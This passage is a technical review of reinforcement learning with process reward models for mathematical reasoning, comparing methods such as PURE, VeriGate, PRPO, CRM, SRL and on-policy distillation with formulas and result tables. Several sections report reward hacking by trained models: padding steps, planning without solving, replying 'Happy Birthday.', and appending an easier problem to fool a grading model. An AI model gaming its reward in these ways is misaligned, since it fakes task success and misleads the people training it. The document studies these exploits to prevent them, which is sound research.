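Training every prefix on the final outcome has an obvious drawback. A mistake that the model later corrects gets a good label, just as it can with rollout labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) addresses this by tracking whether the solution currently contains an unresolved error. For each step, its PRM predicts a break probability $a_t$, the chance that the step introduces an error into a sound solution, and a repair probability $c_t$, the chance that it resolves an existing error. The probability that the solution is sound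 after the step is

$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1 - a_t) + (1 - p_{t-1})\,c_t.$$

Suppose the counting solution is sound with probability 0.95 before the wrong addition. If that step has a break probability of 0.9 and a repair probability of 0.05, the probability that the solution is sound falls to about 0.10. If the next step identifies the mistake and has a repair probability of 0.8 and a break probability of 0.02, the probability rises to about 0.82.

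Unlike the implicit PRM, this PRM also uses human step labels. The team mixed 20% of PRM800K with final-answer labels from another dataset. The final-answer labels train only the last probability directly, but the formula passes their effect back to earlier steps. That effect fades quickly in the trained PRM. At the median step, only about 9% of a change in the previous probability carries over. Even so, preventing final-answer labels from training earlier steps lowered results in every test.

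During reinforcement learning, the method uses step scores only where outcome rewards give no signal. If at least one of eight attempts succeeds, the policy gets an ordinary outcome-based update. If all eight fail, the algorithm normalises the step scores across the group and credits each score only to its own step. Unlike PRIME, the method therefore doesn't exclude unsolved problems, and it avoids the cancellation that summing later scores causes.

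The team trained Qwen3-4B on 8,000 problems and measured average accuracy over 16 attempts on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | AIME | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 23.3% | 59.2% |
| GRPO, outcome reward only | 23.3% | 63.0% |
| + PRM trained on human step labels | 16.7% | 59.0% |
| + Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 31.1% | 63.3% |
| + Reasoning State Propagation | 38.9% | 65.4% |

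The gain over outcome rewards comes entirely from AIME. On the other five benchmarks, GRPO averages 70.9% and Reasoning State Propagation 70.7%. This pattern is plausible, since help with failed groups should matter most on a test like AIME, but the result depends on one small test and needs to be replicated.

The PRM helped only when trained on both final-answer labels and human step labels. The policy reached 61.6% with final-answer labels alone and 59.8% with human step labels alone, both below GRPO without step scores. Final-answer labels may be too indirect for the PRM to distinguish promising failed attempts from hopeless ones. The team did not measure pass@k at large k, so the AIME result could reflect more reliable solutions to problems that Qwen3-4B already solved occasionally.

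### Process Reward Learning

Unlike the papers on the other methods, *PRL* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) directly claims that its method, Process Reward Learning, widens a model's reach. The method starts from an objective that maximises the outcome reward while penalising departures from a reference model. Dividing this objective into intermediate steps turns the final reward into process rewards without a separate reward model or a tree search.

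Yao and colleagues describe the result as essentially equivalent to the original objective. The method therefore should not change which policy is best, and if the penalty and reference are fixed, the limit that Clay and colleagues derived for outcome rewards still applies. Any benefit would have to come from bringing training closer to the best policy.

According to the paper's abstract, the method improves both average accuracy over *n* attempts and pass@*n*, which Yao and colleagues interpret as a broader reasoning boundary. The strength of that claim depends on the value of *n* and the size of the gain, and the abstract gives neither. A gain at small *n* may only mean that the model more often solves problems that the earlier model already solved.

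## The PURE experiments and how models exploit step scores

Adding up step scores rewards length as well as quality. A solution with five correct steps scored 0.9 each gets 4.5, while one with fourteen trivial steps at 0.9 and one wrong step at −0.8 gets 11.8. Using the lowest step score instead reverses the ranking, because the first solution gets 0.9 and the second gets −0.8.

Padding is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the task better. Progress rewards resist padding because they telescope, but most PRMs score correctness, and those scores add up across steps. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) cites *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues, 2024) as an earlier warning that reinforcement learning against a reward model is prone to hacking.

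Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that models exploit step scores because reinforcement learning adds them together. When researchers use a PRM to choose among finished solutions, they usually judge each solution by its worst step. The team's method, PURE, does the same in training.

### Taking the minimum

Let $r_t$ be the PRM's score for step $t$ of an $n$-step solution, and let $w$ be the step with the lowest score. PURE credits each step with

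$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w, \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

The worst step and everything before it share its score, because the earlier steps led to it. Later steps get nothing, because they can't change the minimum. To avoid rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues rescale the scores and then sum them as usual:

$$r_t^* = \frac{e^{-r_t/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_t.$$

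The fraction is a softmax weight that favours low scores. As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest-scoring step, and the sum approaches that step's score. The team used $T = 0.1$.

The table applies both rules to the earlier counting problem. The step scores are invented, and the credits are shown before the algorithm subtracts a baseline.

| Step | Step score | Credit from summing | Credit from PURE |
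|---|---|---|---|
| 1. There are 33 multiples of 3 | 0.9 | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| 2. There are 20 multiples of 5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.8 |
| 3. There are 6 multiples of both | 0.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| 4. The total is 33 + 20 + 6 = 59 | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| 5. The answer is 59 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

Summing step scores encourages the opening steps and discourages the ones that calculate the answer. Cheng and colleagues show the same pattern in a real training example, where three planning steps precede six solution steps. The update makes the planning more likely and the incorrect solution steps less likely, so the model can get a higher reward by planning without solving anything. PURE removes that incentive, but it penalises the useful third step as heavily as the mistake, much as an outcome reward would.

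### Step scores, answer checks and a mixture

The team trained its PRM on PRM800K, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The PRM was good by the usual measures. Its average F1 on ProcessBench was 57.5, slightly above the best open PRM in the original benchmark. When it was used to select one of 1,024 solutions to each MATH problem, the selected solution was correct 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for selecting the most common answer.

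Cheng and colleagues then trained three versions of each of three base models on about 8,000 MATH problems, with eight attempts per problem. One version used only step scores, and another used only answer checks. The mixed version used step scores on every problem and answer checks on a randomly chosen tenth of them. The table gives average single-attempt accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

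| Base model | Before training | Answer checks only | Step scores only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Step scores alone did about as well as answer checks. The runs with step scores needed only about 30% as many updates to match the answer-only run's accuracy on MATH-500.

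The mixed version has the highest average for every model, but its best average, 53.3% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, depends on one small test. On the 40 problems of AMC23, the mixed version of that model scored 82.5%, while the other two versions each scored 60.0%. On the remaining four benchmarks it averaged 46.0%, compared with 45.3% for answer checks and 45.4% for step scores. The mixed version's advantage on the other two models is spread more evenly across the benchmarks.

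Training with summed scores collapsed at update 25, and by update 80 average accuracy had fallen to about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. The mixed version also collapsed, even though it included answer checks on a tenth of the problems.

Taking the minimum delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. In the run that Cheng and colleagues plot, hacking began in the step-only version at update 270, when the PRM's reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Every step-only run eventually collapsed in this way. The accuracies in the table come from each run's best saved checkpoint, which for step-only runs was saved before the collapse. Finding that checkpoint requires checking answers, so step-only training still needed some known answers.

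All these accuracies come from one greedy answer per problem, so they don't show whether PURE widens the base model's reach.

### Plans, single steps and empty answers

Cheng and colleagues describe three exploits. The first is thinking without solving, which summing step scores encourages. When asked for the value of 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, which is 12, the model wrote seven headed steps about identities that might help and ended with an instruction to add the results, but it never calculated anything. No single step was clearly wrong, so a PRM that checks for errors had little to penalise.

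The second exploit is to write the whole solution as one step. It appeared when the team tried a different baseline, which subtracted the average step score of the other responses once for every step. Suppose every response has a worst-step score of 0.5 and the average rescaled score is 0.05 per step. A ten-step response starts with a credit of 0.5 − 10 × 0.05 = 0, while a one-step response gets 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45. The PRM identified steps by the blank lines between them, so the model stopped writing blank lines. In one example, it wrote a single block of text in which it placed a triangle wrongly on a coordinate grid and got √545 for a length that should be 30. The team fixed this by averaging over tokens, dividing by the maximum response length.

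In the third exploit, which ended the step-only runs, the model answered mathematics problems with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or wrote nothing. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a harmless opening line can get a high score even when it is the entire response. Taking the minimum step score doesn't help, because a response with one harmless step has no bad step to lower its score. Cheng and colleagues consider this exploit inevitable with their kind of PRM and recommend adding answer checks. They also suggest PRMs that write out their reasoning before giving a score.

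Answer checks can also reward bad responses. In a separate run, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B with the mixed version and doubled the step scores. Until update 360, the long, repetitive responses were all wrong and did no visible damage. At update 361, some long, highly repetitive responses passed the answer check for the first time. By update 365, rewards and accuracy had collapsed.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that these false successes caused the collapse by rewarding repetition. They then tried marking repetitive responses as wrong, using a detector that looked for exact repeats, but training still collapsed. They report that the model had learned to repeat itself in different words, which the detector couldn't catch. Their explanation for the original collapse is plausible, but the evidence is mostly the timing within one run, and the intervention that should have confirmed it failed.

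### Exploiting a PRM that writes out its verdict

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tested the kind of PRM that Cheng and colleagues recommend. The model is a 14-billion-parameter language model that reads a whole solution, comments on each step, marks it correct or incorrect, and then judges the answer. To produce training labels without known answers, Rahman's team had a 32-billion-parameter model check each solution 16 times and labelled each step by majority vote.

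The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which the team first fine-tuned to write its steps and answers inside tags. This table compares two versions of the PRM with answer checks.

| Reward | PRM's F1 on ProcessBench | Policy's average accuracy on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned starting policy) | – | 34.5% |
| Answer checks | – | 43.9% |
| PRM that only marks the steps | 67.5 | 44.1% |
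| PRM that explains each mark | 65.7 | 47.4% |

The PRM that was better at finding errors trained the weaker policy. A benchmark of fixed solutions can't measure how well a PRM holds up against a policy that is learning to exploit it. In the run that reached 47.4%, the PRM's final verdict was the only reward and every token in a response received the same advantage, so the result doesn't show the effect of step-level credit. Marking the steps may have improved the verdict, but the policy learned from it as it would from an outcome reward.

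Before Rahman and colleagues restricted the format, the policy learned to exploit even the verdict by attempting the problem and then appending an unrelated one that it could solve. The PRM judged the appended problem and gave full marks. Within 50 to 100 updates, the training reward reached its maximum while accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero. The team stopped this by requiring exactly one answer and allowing no text after it.

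Adding step marks to the reward led to two more exploits. One version gave 60% of the weight to the verdict and 40% to the share of steps that the PRM marked correct. The policy learned *step inflation*, splitting simple operations into many small steps. A problem that took 19 steps at update 80 took 39 by update 270. So averaging the scores doesn't prevent padding either. A failed five-step solution with one wrong step earns 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32, and splitting its correct steps until there are 19 of them raises this to 0.38. The difference is small, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so when every attempt in a group fails, small differences become full-sized advantages.

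In the opposite exploit, *step reduction*, the policy collapsed its solutions into a single step under a reward that divided each step's mark by the number of steps. Rahman and colleagues explain that one step then earns a perfect 1 instead of many diluted scores. Division alone doesn't fully explain this, because ten correct steps at 0.1 each also sum to 1. The formula also subtracts an average from every step before summing, as in PURE's second exploit. If the average is 0.1, ten steps start with a total of 0, while a single step gets 0.9.

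A rule called Selective Advantage gave the best results on a subset of three benchmarks, averaging 44.0% against 41.1% for the verdict alone. It starts with the verdict's advantage and sets it to zero wherever the step marks disagree, so correct steps in a failed solution are not penalised and wrong steps in a successful solution get no credit. Without a penalty on the number of steps, this version also led to step inflation. The PRM missed most of the errors in very long solutions, so the rule could correct little.

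### What each remedy gives up

*VeriGate* uses the answer check to assign rewards unless every attempt in a group fails. Like Reasoning State Propagation, it switches to step scores only in that case, but it credits each step with its own score plus all later ones and normalises these totals across the group. Groups with a success therefore get no step-level credit, but the policy can't easily exploit their reward signal.

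The gate matters more than the step-level credit. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy over six benchmarks works out as follows.

| Reward | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Product of all step scores, as one reward per trace | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Later step scores summed for each step | 21.7% | 27.8% |

VeriGate's average score is 3.0 points higher than ordinary GRPO's 24.8%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the gain is 1.6 points. The paper's headline improvements of about 20% and 12% appear to be averages of the relative gains on each benchmark. Most of the larger figure comes from AMC, where a rise from 15.1% to 27.7% is a relative gain of 83.5%.

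VeriGate sums future scores, which is the rule that Cheng and colleagues blame for hacking. The VeriGate paper argues that normalising the totals protects against this, and proves that the advantages don't change if all the totals for a problem shift or scale together. However, padding raises the totals of only one trace. In a failed group, a trace with scores of 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0 has a total of 3 at its first step, while one with fourteen trivial steps and an error has a total of 14. Normalising still leaves the padded trace ahead. The hacking is limited instead because failed groups are only part of the training data, and how large a part depends on the problems. The untrained 1.5B model produced no success on 45.6% of problems in MATH and 82.9% in DAPO-MATH, a harder set.

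A comparison with a second PRM suggests that VeriGate reduces hacking. When the policy was trained on the product of Qwen's PRM scores, its solutions averaged 0.51 under that PRM but only 0.03 under Math-Shepherd's, which was not used in training. VeriGate's solutions averaged 0.20 under Qwen's PRM and 0.14 under Math-Shepherd's.

Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, keep the step scores active in every group. Each part of a response gets its own PRM score $r$, normalised with a fixed mean and standard deviation, plus the difference between the response's outcome reward $R$ and the group average $\bar{R}$:

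$$A = \frac{r - 0.5}{0.289} + (R - \bar{R}).$$

Each part's score applies only to that part, so extra steps don't build up credit at the start of the response. The method also chooses where to cut the response, at up to five points where the model was least certain of the next token, so the model can't change the number of steps by adding or omitting blank lines. But the results depend heavily on where the cuts fall. A 1.5B model scored 64.4% on MATH with these cuts, 29.8% with parts of equal length and 2.4% with random cuts.

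The fixed mean helps keep training stable. When the team instead normalised scores using the scores of the current responses, accuracy rose at first and then dropped to nearly zero from the sixth pass through the data. Ding and colleagues suspect that once most steps score well, adequate steps fall far below the average, so the update suppresses steps that the solution needs.

PRPO reached 72.0% on MATH with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 69.8% for GRPO and 71.4% for the PRPO team's own run of PURE. With only 500 test problems, the gap between PRPO and PURE is weak evidence that PRPO is better.

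Zhang and colleagues make padding unprofitable by changing what the PRM predicts. In their conditional reward modelling (CRM), the PRM estimates $h_t$, the probability that step $t$ makes the solution irrecoverably wrong, given that it was sound before. The estimated probability that an $n$-step solution ends correctly, $S_n$, is the product of all the factors $1 - h_t$, and the reward for each step is the logarithm of its factor:

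$$r_t = \log(1 - h_t), \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t = \log S_n.$$

No reward can be positive, so extra steps never raise the total. The rewards for five sound steps with $h_t = 0.02$ sum to −0.10, while those for fourteen such steps and one with $h_t = 0.9$ sum to −2.59, so summing now ranks the two solutions correctly.

Under this definition, nothing can raise the estimate once a solution has gone wrong, so a model earns no credit for noticing and repairing a mistake. Reasoning State Propagation, by contrast, gives its PRM a separate repair probability. The definition may also reward empty answers, since a response with one harmless step could score close to zero, the highest reward available. The PRM therefore has to learn that a response that stops too soon is wrong.

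Zhang and colleagues justify the reward by potential-based shaping, but their runs without answer checks have no separate original reward whose optimal policy the shaping could preserve. In these runs, the policy maximises the PRM's estimate of success, so the results depend on the quality of that estimate.

The estimate worked well in practice. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with ordinary PRM rewards, its responses soon became long and repetitive, and its accuracy fell while its rewards rose. CRM training remained stable. Without answer checks, CRM averaged 48.5% over six benchmarks, compared with 43.7% for answer checks alone and 42.2% for PURE without answer checks. Some of this lead comes from the 2024 AIME, where CRM scored 43.3%. Adding answer checks lowered that score to 33.3%, a difference of three problems, which gives an idea of the noise.

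CRM still needed known answers before reinforcement learning began, because its PRM learned from Math-Shepherd's rollout labels. The labels for the first wrong step were essential. When Zhang and colleagues removed them, accuracy at choosing among solutions fell from 47.0% to 38.2% as the number of candidates grew from eight to 128. With all the labels, accuracy rose from 53.0% to 56.6% over the same range. Adding candidates can lower accuracy because it gives more chances to find a wrong solution that the PRM overrates.

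### Credit for steps in failed traces

The argument that process rewards help a model reach behaviours the base model rarely produces depends on rewarding good steps in traces that still fail. In the earlier task of twenty steps, each with an even chance of being right, suppose a perfect judge gives 0.9 to every right step and −0.8 to every wrong one. If each step's reward is its own score, a right first step receives 1.7 more than a wrong one.

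Taking the minimum removes almost all of that difference. After a right first step, the worst score is still −0.8 unless the other nineteen steps are also right, which happens once in 524,288 attempts. A right first step therefore raises the average reward by only about 0.000003 compared with a wrong one. With a perfect judge, the minimum is equivalent to an outcome reward for flawless solutions, and the model again needs about a million attempts to find its first success. CRM's summed rewards have the same problem, because nearly every trace eventually incurs the penalty for an irrecoverable error. Neither method gives a trace that fails at step nineteen more reward than one that fails at step two.

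Real PRMs give graded scores, so the lowest step score can still be higher for a failed trace with a doubtful step than for one with a blatant error. That may help explain how PURE learned without answer checks. But this difference in scores rewards milder mistakes rather than progress towards a solution.

The methods treat a sound step before the error in a failed trace very differently.

| Method | When other attempts succeed | When every attempt fails |
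|---|---|---|
| GRPO with answer checks | Penalised | No update |
| PURE with step scores | Shares the worst step's score | Shares the worst step's score |
| Selective Advantage | No update | No update if every verdict is negative |
| VeriGate | Penalised | Credit for its own and later scores |
| PRPO | Own score, reduced because the trace failed | Own score |
| CRM | Shares the later penalty | Shares the later penalty |

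Whether tying step scores to correct answers removes the signal therefore depends on how a method ties them. Under PRPO's formula, with outcome rewards of 1 and −1 and eight attempts, a step that scores 0.9 in a failed attempt gets an advantage of +1.38 if every attempt fails, +1.13 if one succeeds, and −0.37 if seven succeed. The method thus encourages good steps in failed attempts at hard problems, where partial progress matters most, and relies more on the final answer when problems are easy.

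However, VeriGate and PRPO keep this signal by relying on the PRM when a group has no correct answer to counteract misleading step scores. Ding and colleagues found that training on step scores alone shortened responses until only meaningless strings remained, and PRPO's update also uses only step scores in such groups. PRMs may also be least reliable in these groups. *VeriGate* reports that its PRM's scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on DAPO-MATH, where many correct solutions scored low.

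The direct evidence on unsolved problems is discouraging. *VeriGate* collected problems that the 1.5B model still failed on every attempt after one pass of GRPO, including 2,969 from MATH, and trained only on such problems. The answer reward stayed close to zero with GRPO, the product of step scores and VeriGate. After training on the unsolved MATH problems, the model scored 35.0% on MATH-500 with VeriGate and 20.0% with GRPO. But GRPO on the full MATH set reached 39.8%, so the step scores may have preserved existing ability more than they added to it.

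Two of the papers measured pass@k after training. Rahman and colleagues found that their explaining PRM matched or beat answer checks on all six benchmarks at k = 16, which is too small to detect rare solutions. Ding and colleagues went up to k = 128, where PRPO solved 48.3% of the 2025 AIME problems, PURE 44.8% and GRPO 41.4%. On the 2024 AIME, PRPO solved 60.0%, and PURE and GRPO both solved 63.3%. These curves are very noisy. GRPO's score on the 2025 AIME fell from 37.9% with 32 attempts to 27.6% with 64, which could not happen if the 64 attempts included the original 32. Ding and colleagues also plotted no curve for the base model, so even a clear lead over GRPO would not show that step scores had helped the model solve problems the base model could not.

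## Step rewards from expert solutions for problems the model never solves

When every attempt at a problem fails, the answer check gives GRPO no training signal, and labels based on rollouts are all zero. The failed attempts may teach the model to avoid some mistakes, but they don't contain the solution. Unless a later attempt succeeds by luck, the missing information has to come from another source, such as a written solution, a stronger model or the known answer.

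The simplest approach is to train the model to imitate written solutions. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's traces did better at every k. However, small models often learn poorly from a few long, difficult examples. In *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025) instead use the expert's solution to score the model's own steps. They claim their method, SRL, teaches small models to solve problems they could not learn from either imitation or outcome rewards.

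### Scoring resemblance to an expert's step

SRL cuts an expert's solution into steps and makes each step a separate task. The model reads the problem and the expert's earlier steps, reasons in a scratch section, and writes the next step. The reward ignores the scratch section and compares the step with the expert's version:

$$R = \frac{2M}{|S_1| + |S_2|}.$$

$|S_1|$ and $|S_2|$ are the lengths of the two steps, and $M$ is the amount of matching text. A standard Python routine finds the longest stretch that the two steps share, then searches for further matches on either side of it. Identical steps get a reward of 1, steps with nothing in common get 0, and a response in the wrong format gets −1. GRPO then compares eight attempts at the same step.

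This design avoids several problems with PRM rewards. Later mistakes can't lower a step's reward, because the task ends with that step. Padding lowers the reward by making the step longer than the expert's. The model also practises late steps from the first update, whereas ordinary training reaches them only after the earlier steps have become reliable.

The drawback is that the reward measures wording. If the expert's fourth step in the earlier counting problem is "33 + 20 − 6 = 47", the routine compares its characters with those in the model's step.

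| Model's step | Correct? | Matching characters | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 + 20 − 6 = 47 | yes | 16 | 1.00 |
| 33 + 20 + 6 = 59 | no | 13 | 0.81 |
| 53 − 6 = 47 | yes | 10 | 0.74 |

In a group of just these three attempts, GRPO would assign advantages of +1.4, −0.4 and −1.0. The update would discourage the shorter correct step more than the mistake.

Over many attempts, steps that follow the expert's approach should still score higher on average. The graded score also gives the model some direction when no attempt contains the right step, which a strict checker could not do. But imitating the wording of a clever step may not bring the model closer to the idea behind it. Deng and colleagues also found that results improved when the prompt included the title of the expert's next step. Choosing what to do next may be the most difficult part of a hard problem, and the title partly reveals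 that choice.

### SRL and other uses of the same solutions

For mathematics, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on s1K-1.1, a set of 1,000 hard questions with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Another model rewrote the solutions as numbered steps. One baseline, R³, uses the same solutions as SRL but rewards only the final answer. It starts the model near the end of an expert solution and gradually moves the starting point toward the beginning.

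| Training | Three contests, 32 attempts per problem | All seven scores |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 22.4% | 24.6% |
| Imitating R1's full reasoning | 12.0% | 16.6% |
| Imitating R1's shorter solutions | 15.0% | 16.3% |
| Outcome reward | 23.5% | 24.5% |
| R³ | 23.3% | 26.6% |
| SRL | 23.9% | 26.9% |
| SRL, then outcome reward | 24.7% | 28.3% |

The first column averages single-attempt accuracy on AMC23 and the 2024 and 2025 AIMEs. The second also includes accuracy with one greedy answer per problem on each contest, and a score on Minerva. The paper reports an overall average of 27.6% for SRL, but the seven scores it lists average 26.9%.

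Imitating the expert's solutions made the model much worse, so having them was not enough. Training on them with SRL or R³ worked far better, even though R³ has no step scores. SRL leads R³ by 0.6 points in the first column and 0.3 in the second, while a single AIME problem changes a greedy score by 3.3 points. On this evidence, step rewards add little when both methods have the same solutions.

SRL also depends on a filter that discards a task when all its attempts get nearly the same reward. Without the filter, the average was 24.7%, almost the same as before training. Rewarding the whole solution for its similarity to the expert's, instead of rewarding each step, gave an average of 25.9%.

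None of these results directly tests the claim about previously unlearnable problems. Deng and colleagues do not report which problems the starting policy never solved, or whether SRL made them solvable. They also do not report pass@k for k above 1.

The gains were larger in software engineering. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on 5,000 verified traces by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, comparing its commands with Claude's. When the model had to find the relevant files itself, training raised the share of issues it resolved on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming issues, from 3.2% to 8.6%. An earlier model, trained by imitation from the same starting point but on different data, resolved 4.2%. Each figure again comes from one greedy attempt.

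### P2S and a reference path written by the model

Many datasets include answers but no expert solutions. *P2S* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the policy the correct answer and prompts it to write reasoning that leads there. It samples several such paths and keeps the one that makes the correct answer most probable. That path becomes the reference for scoring ordinary attempts, which the policy writes without seeing the answer.

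The score for step $i$ depends on how much the attempt so far raises the policy's probability of writing the rest of the reference:

$$r_i = \max_t \left[\log \pi_\theta(s_t \mid q, p_i) - \log \pi_\theta(s_t \mid q, p_{\text{masked}})\right].$$

Here $q$ is the question, $p_i$ is the attempt up to and including step $i$, and $s_t$ is the reference from point $t$ onwards. The second term leaves out the attempt, so the reward doesn't count how likely the continuation was without it. The maximum over $t$ picks the point in the reference that best continues the attempt. For the last step, the reward is instead the log probability of the correct answer.

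P2S uses these scores only when every attempt in a group fails. In one such case, a step that analysed the wrong dates scored 0.12, while a step in another attempt that found the right facts scored 0.87, although both attempts ended with wrong answers. The method then averages each attempt's step scores, with more weight on later steps, and gives every token in that attempt the same advantage. It can therefore rank failed attempts, but it does not credit individual steps.

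On DROP, a reading test that requires some arithmetic, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached 70.7% accuracy with the path scores and 68.4% without them. On medical questions, P2S reached 24.3% and the version trained on outcomes reached 22.4%. With a randomly chosen reference path, DROP accuracy fell to 66.2%, so using a poor reference was worse than using no path scores.

The only outside information P2S uses is the answer, which an outcome reward also uses. P2S helps the policy learn more from that answer, but the reference can contain only reasoning that the policy can write when given the answer. Zhong and colleagues evaluated single answers to new questions. They did not measure pass@k or separately test questions that the starting policy never solved.

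### A teacher that scores every token

In on-policy distillation, the student writes a trace and a stronger teacher assigns a probability to each of its tokens. As *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) explains, this amounts to a policy gradient with the reward

$$r_t = \log \pi_T(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ is the student. In the counting problem, suppose the student has written "33 + 20" and gives plus and minus a 50% chance each, while the teacher gives minus 99% and plus 1%. Writing plus earns −3.9 and writing minus earns +0.7. The mistake gets its penalty at once, without any successful trace.

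*On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares the method to process reward modelling. In one example, a student model treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as ordinary arithmetic. The teacher model's scores penalise the tokens that begin the misleading phrases, but not the wrong final answer, because it follows predictably from the preceding text.

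Like other policy gradients, the method seldom reinforces a token that the student almost never samples, however strongly the teacher prefers it. As in DistRL, scoring unsampled tokens helps little, because each one is weighted by its probability under the student. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) scores only the student's 16 most likely tokens, so the update never directly raises the probability of any other token that the teacher prefers. Thinking Machines therefore first trains the student to imitate model-written solutions, which can teach it tokens it rarely sampled before.

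*From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (2026) uses on-policy distillation as a warm-up, so that later training on outcomes finds some successes to reinforce. Its analysis adds up the token-level disagreements along the student's traces to get the divergence $D$ between the student's and teacher's distributions over whole traces. By a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, their success rates then satisfy

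$$p_{\text{student}} \ge p_{\text{teacher}} - \sqrt{D/2}.$$

If the teacher solves a problem half the time, this guarantees the student some success only when $D$ is below 0.5. Over 5,000 tokens, that allows an average disagreement of 0.0001 per token. The student may succeed with much more disagreement than that, but matching the teacher closely on most tokens doesn't guarantee success.

A teacher's supervision can also be unreliable on a trace it would not have generated. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* argues that this supervision becomes less reliable further along the student's trace. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that the teacher's probabilities and the answer check can disagree, and uses the check to decide when to trust the teacher. If every trace fails, however, the check can't identify the traces on which the teacher's scores are reliable.

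### Distillation at large k

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares distillation with reinforcement learning from the same 8-billion-parameter checkpoint. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 55.0% to 67.6% but left pass@64 unchanged at 90.0%. Distillation raised accuracy to 74.4% and also improved pass@64, using about a tenth of the GPU hours. The same pattern appeared on the 2025 AIME, where reinforcement learning left pass@64 at 83.3%. Each test has 30 problems, so an improvement in pass@64 could mean only one or two more solved problems.

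*Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used many more attempts, up to 1,024 per problem for mathematics and factual questions and up to 512 for code. Pass@1 rose for all eight pairs of models. Pass@k at the largest k rose in some cases and fell in others.

| Task | Student | Teacher | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
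| Mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base-GRPO | 73.3% | 65.4% |
| Mathematics | DS-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 87.5% | 83.5% |
| Mathematics | DS-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | JustRL-DS-1.5B | 87.5% | 85.0% |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-RL-Math | 79.2% | 83.5% |
| Code | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | 52.3% | 59.5% |
| Code | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-RL-Code | 52.3% | 70.1% |
| Facts | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B-RL-RAR | 29.1% | 38.0% |
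| Facts | Qwen3-1.7B | SESA-8B-search | 29.1% | 37.6% |

The code results are the strongest evidence that training expands the range of problems the model can solve, because a program that passes a set of tests is hard to produce by guessing. The gains on factual questions may reflect new knowledge or a wider range of plausible guesses.

The losses in mathematics arise because pass@k weights problems differently as k changes. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 50% to 80% but lowers it on another from 0.5% to 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from about 25% to 40%, while average pass@1,024 falls from almost 100% to 82%. Ge and colleagues prove that this can happen even with a teacher that is more accurate on every problem, because an update on one problem can harm another.

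The student model can also serve as its own teacher when its prompt includes a reference solution or feedback from the answer check, so a larger model is no longer needed. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) describes several methods of this kind.

### Starting from part of the solution

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) also put extra information in the prompt but keep the ordinary reward for a correct final answer. The prompt contains the opening of a human-written solution and an instruction to continue from there. For each problem, they look for the shortest opening from which the starting policy succeeds at least once. Half the training prompts include this help, and the other half give only the problem. They never train the model to imitate the human text.

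The hard problems are those that the starting policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, failed to solve in any of 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each. The table shows results without any help in the prompt, on these training problems and on HMMT 2025, a contest not in the training set.

| Training | Hard set pass@1 | Hard set pass@16 | HMMT pass@1 | HMMT pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% | 53.0% |
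| Imitating full solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 24.5% | 48.1% |
| Outcome reward | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% | 63.8% |
| POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% | 67.5% |
| Outcome reward, with 1,000 easy problems | 2.2% | 25.1% | 37.0% | 60.1% |
| POPE, with 1,000 easy problems | 14.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% | 70.4% |

The starting policy could solve some of these problems. Its pass@16 on fresh samples was 7.4% (first row), despite the 128 earlier failures. These occasional successes help explain how the outcome reward alone could raise pass@16 to 32.9%. POPE added almost ten points to that, or about 25 of the 256 problems. But the model had trained on these problems with their answers and partial solutions, so the figures may include some memorisation. The HMMT results are a better test of general skill, although POPE's lead over the outcome reward there at k = 16 is only about one problem.

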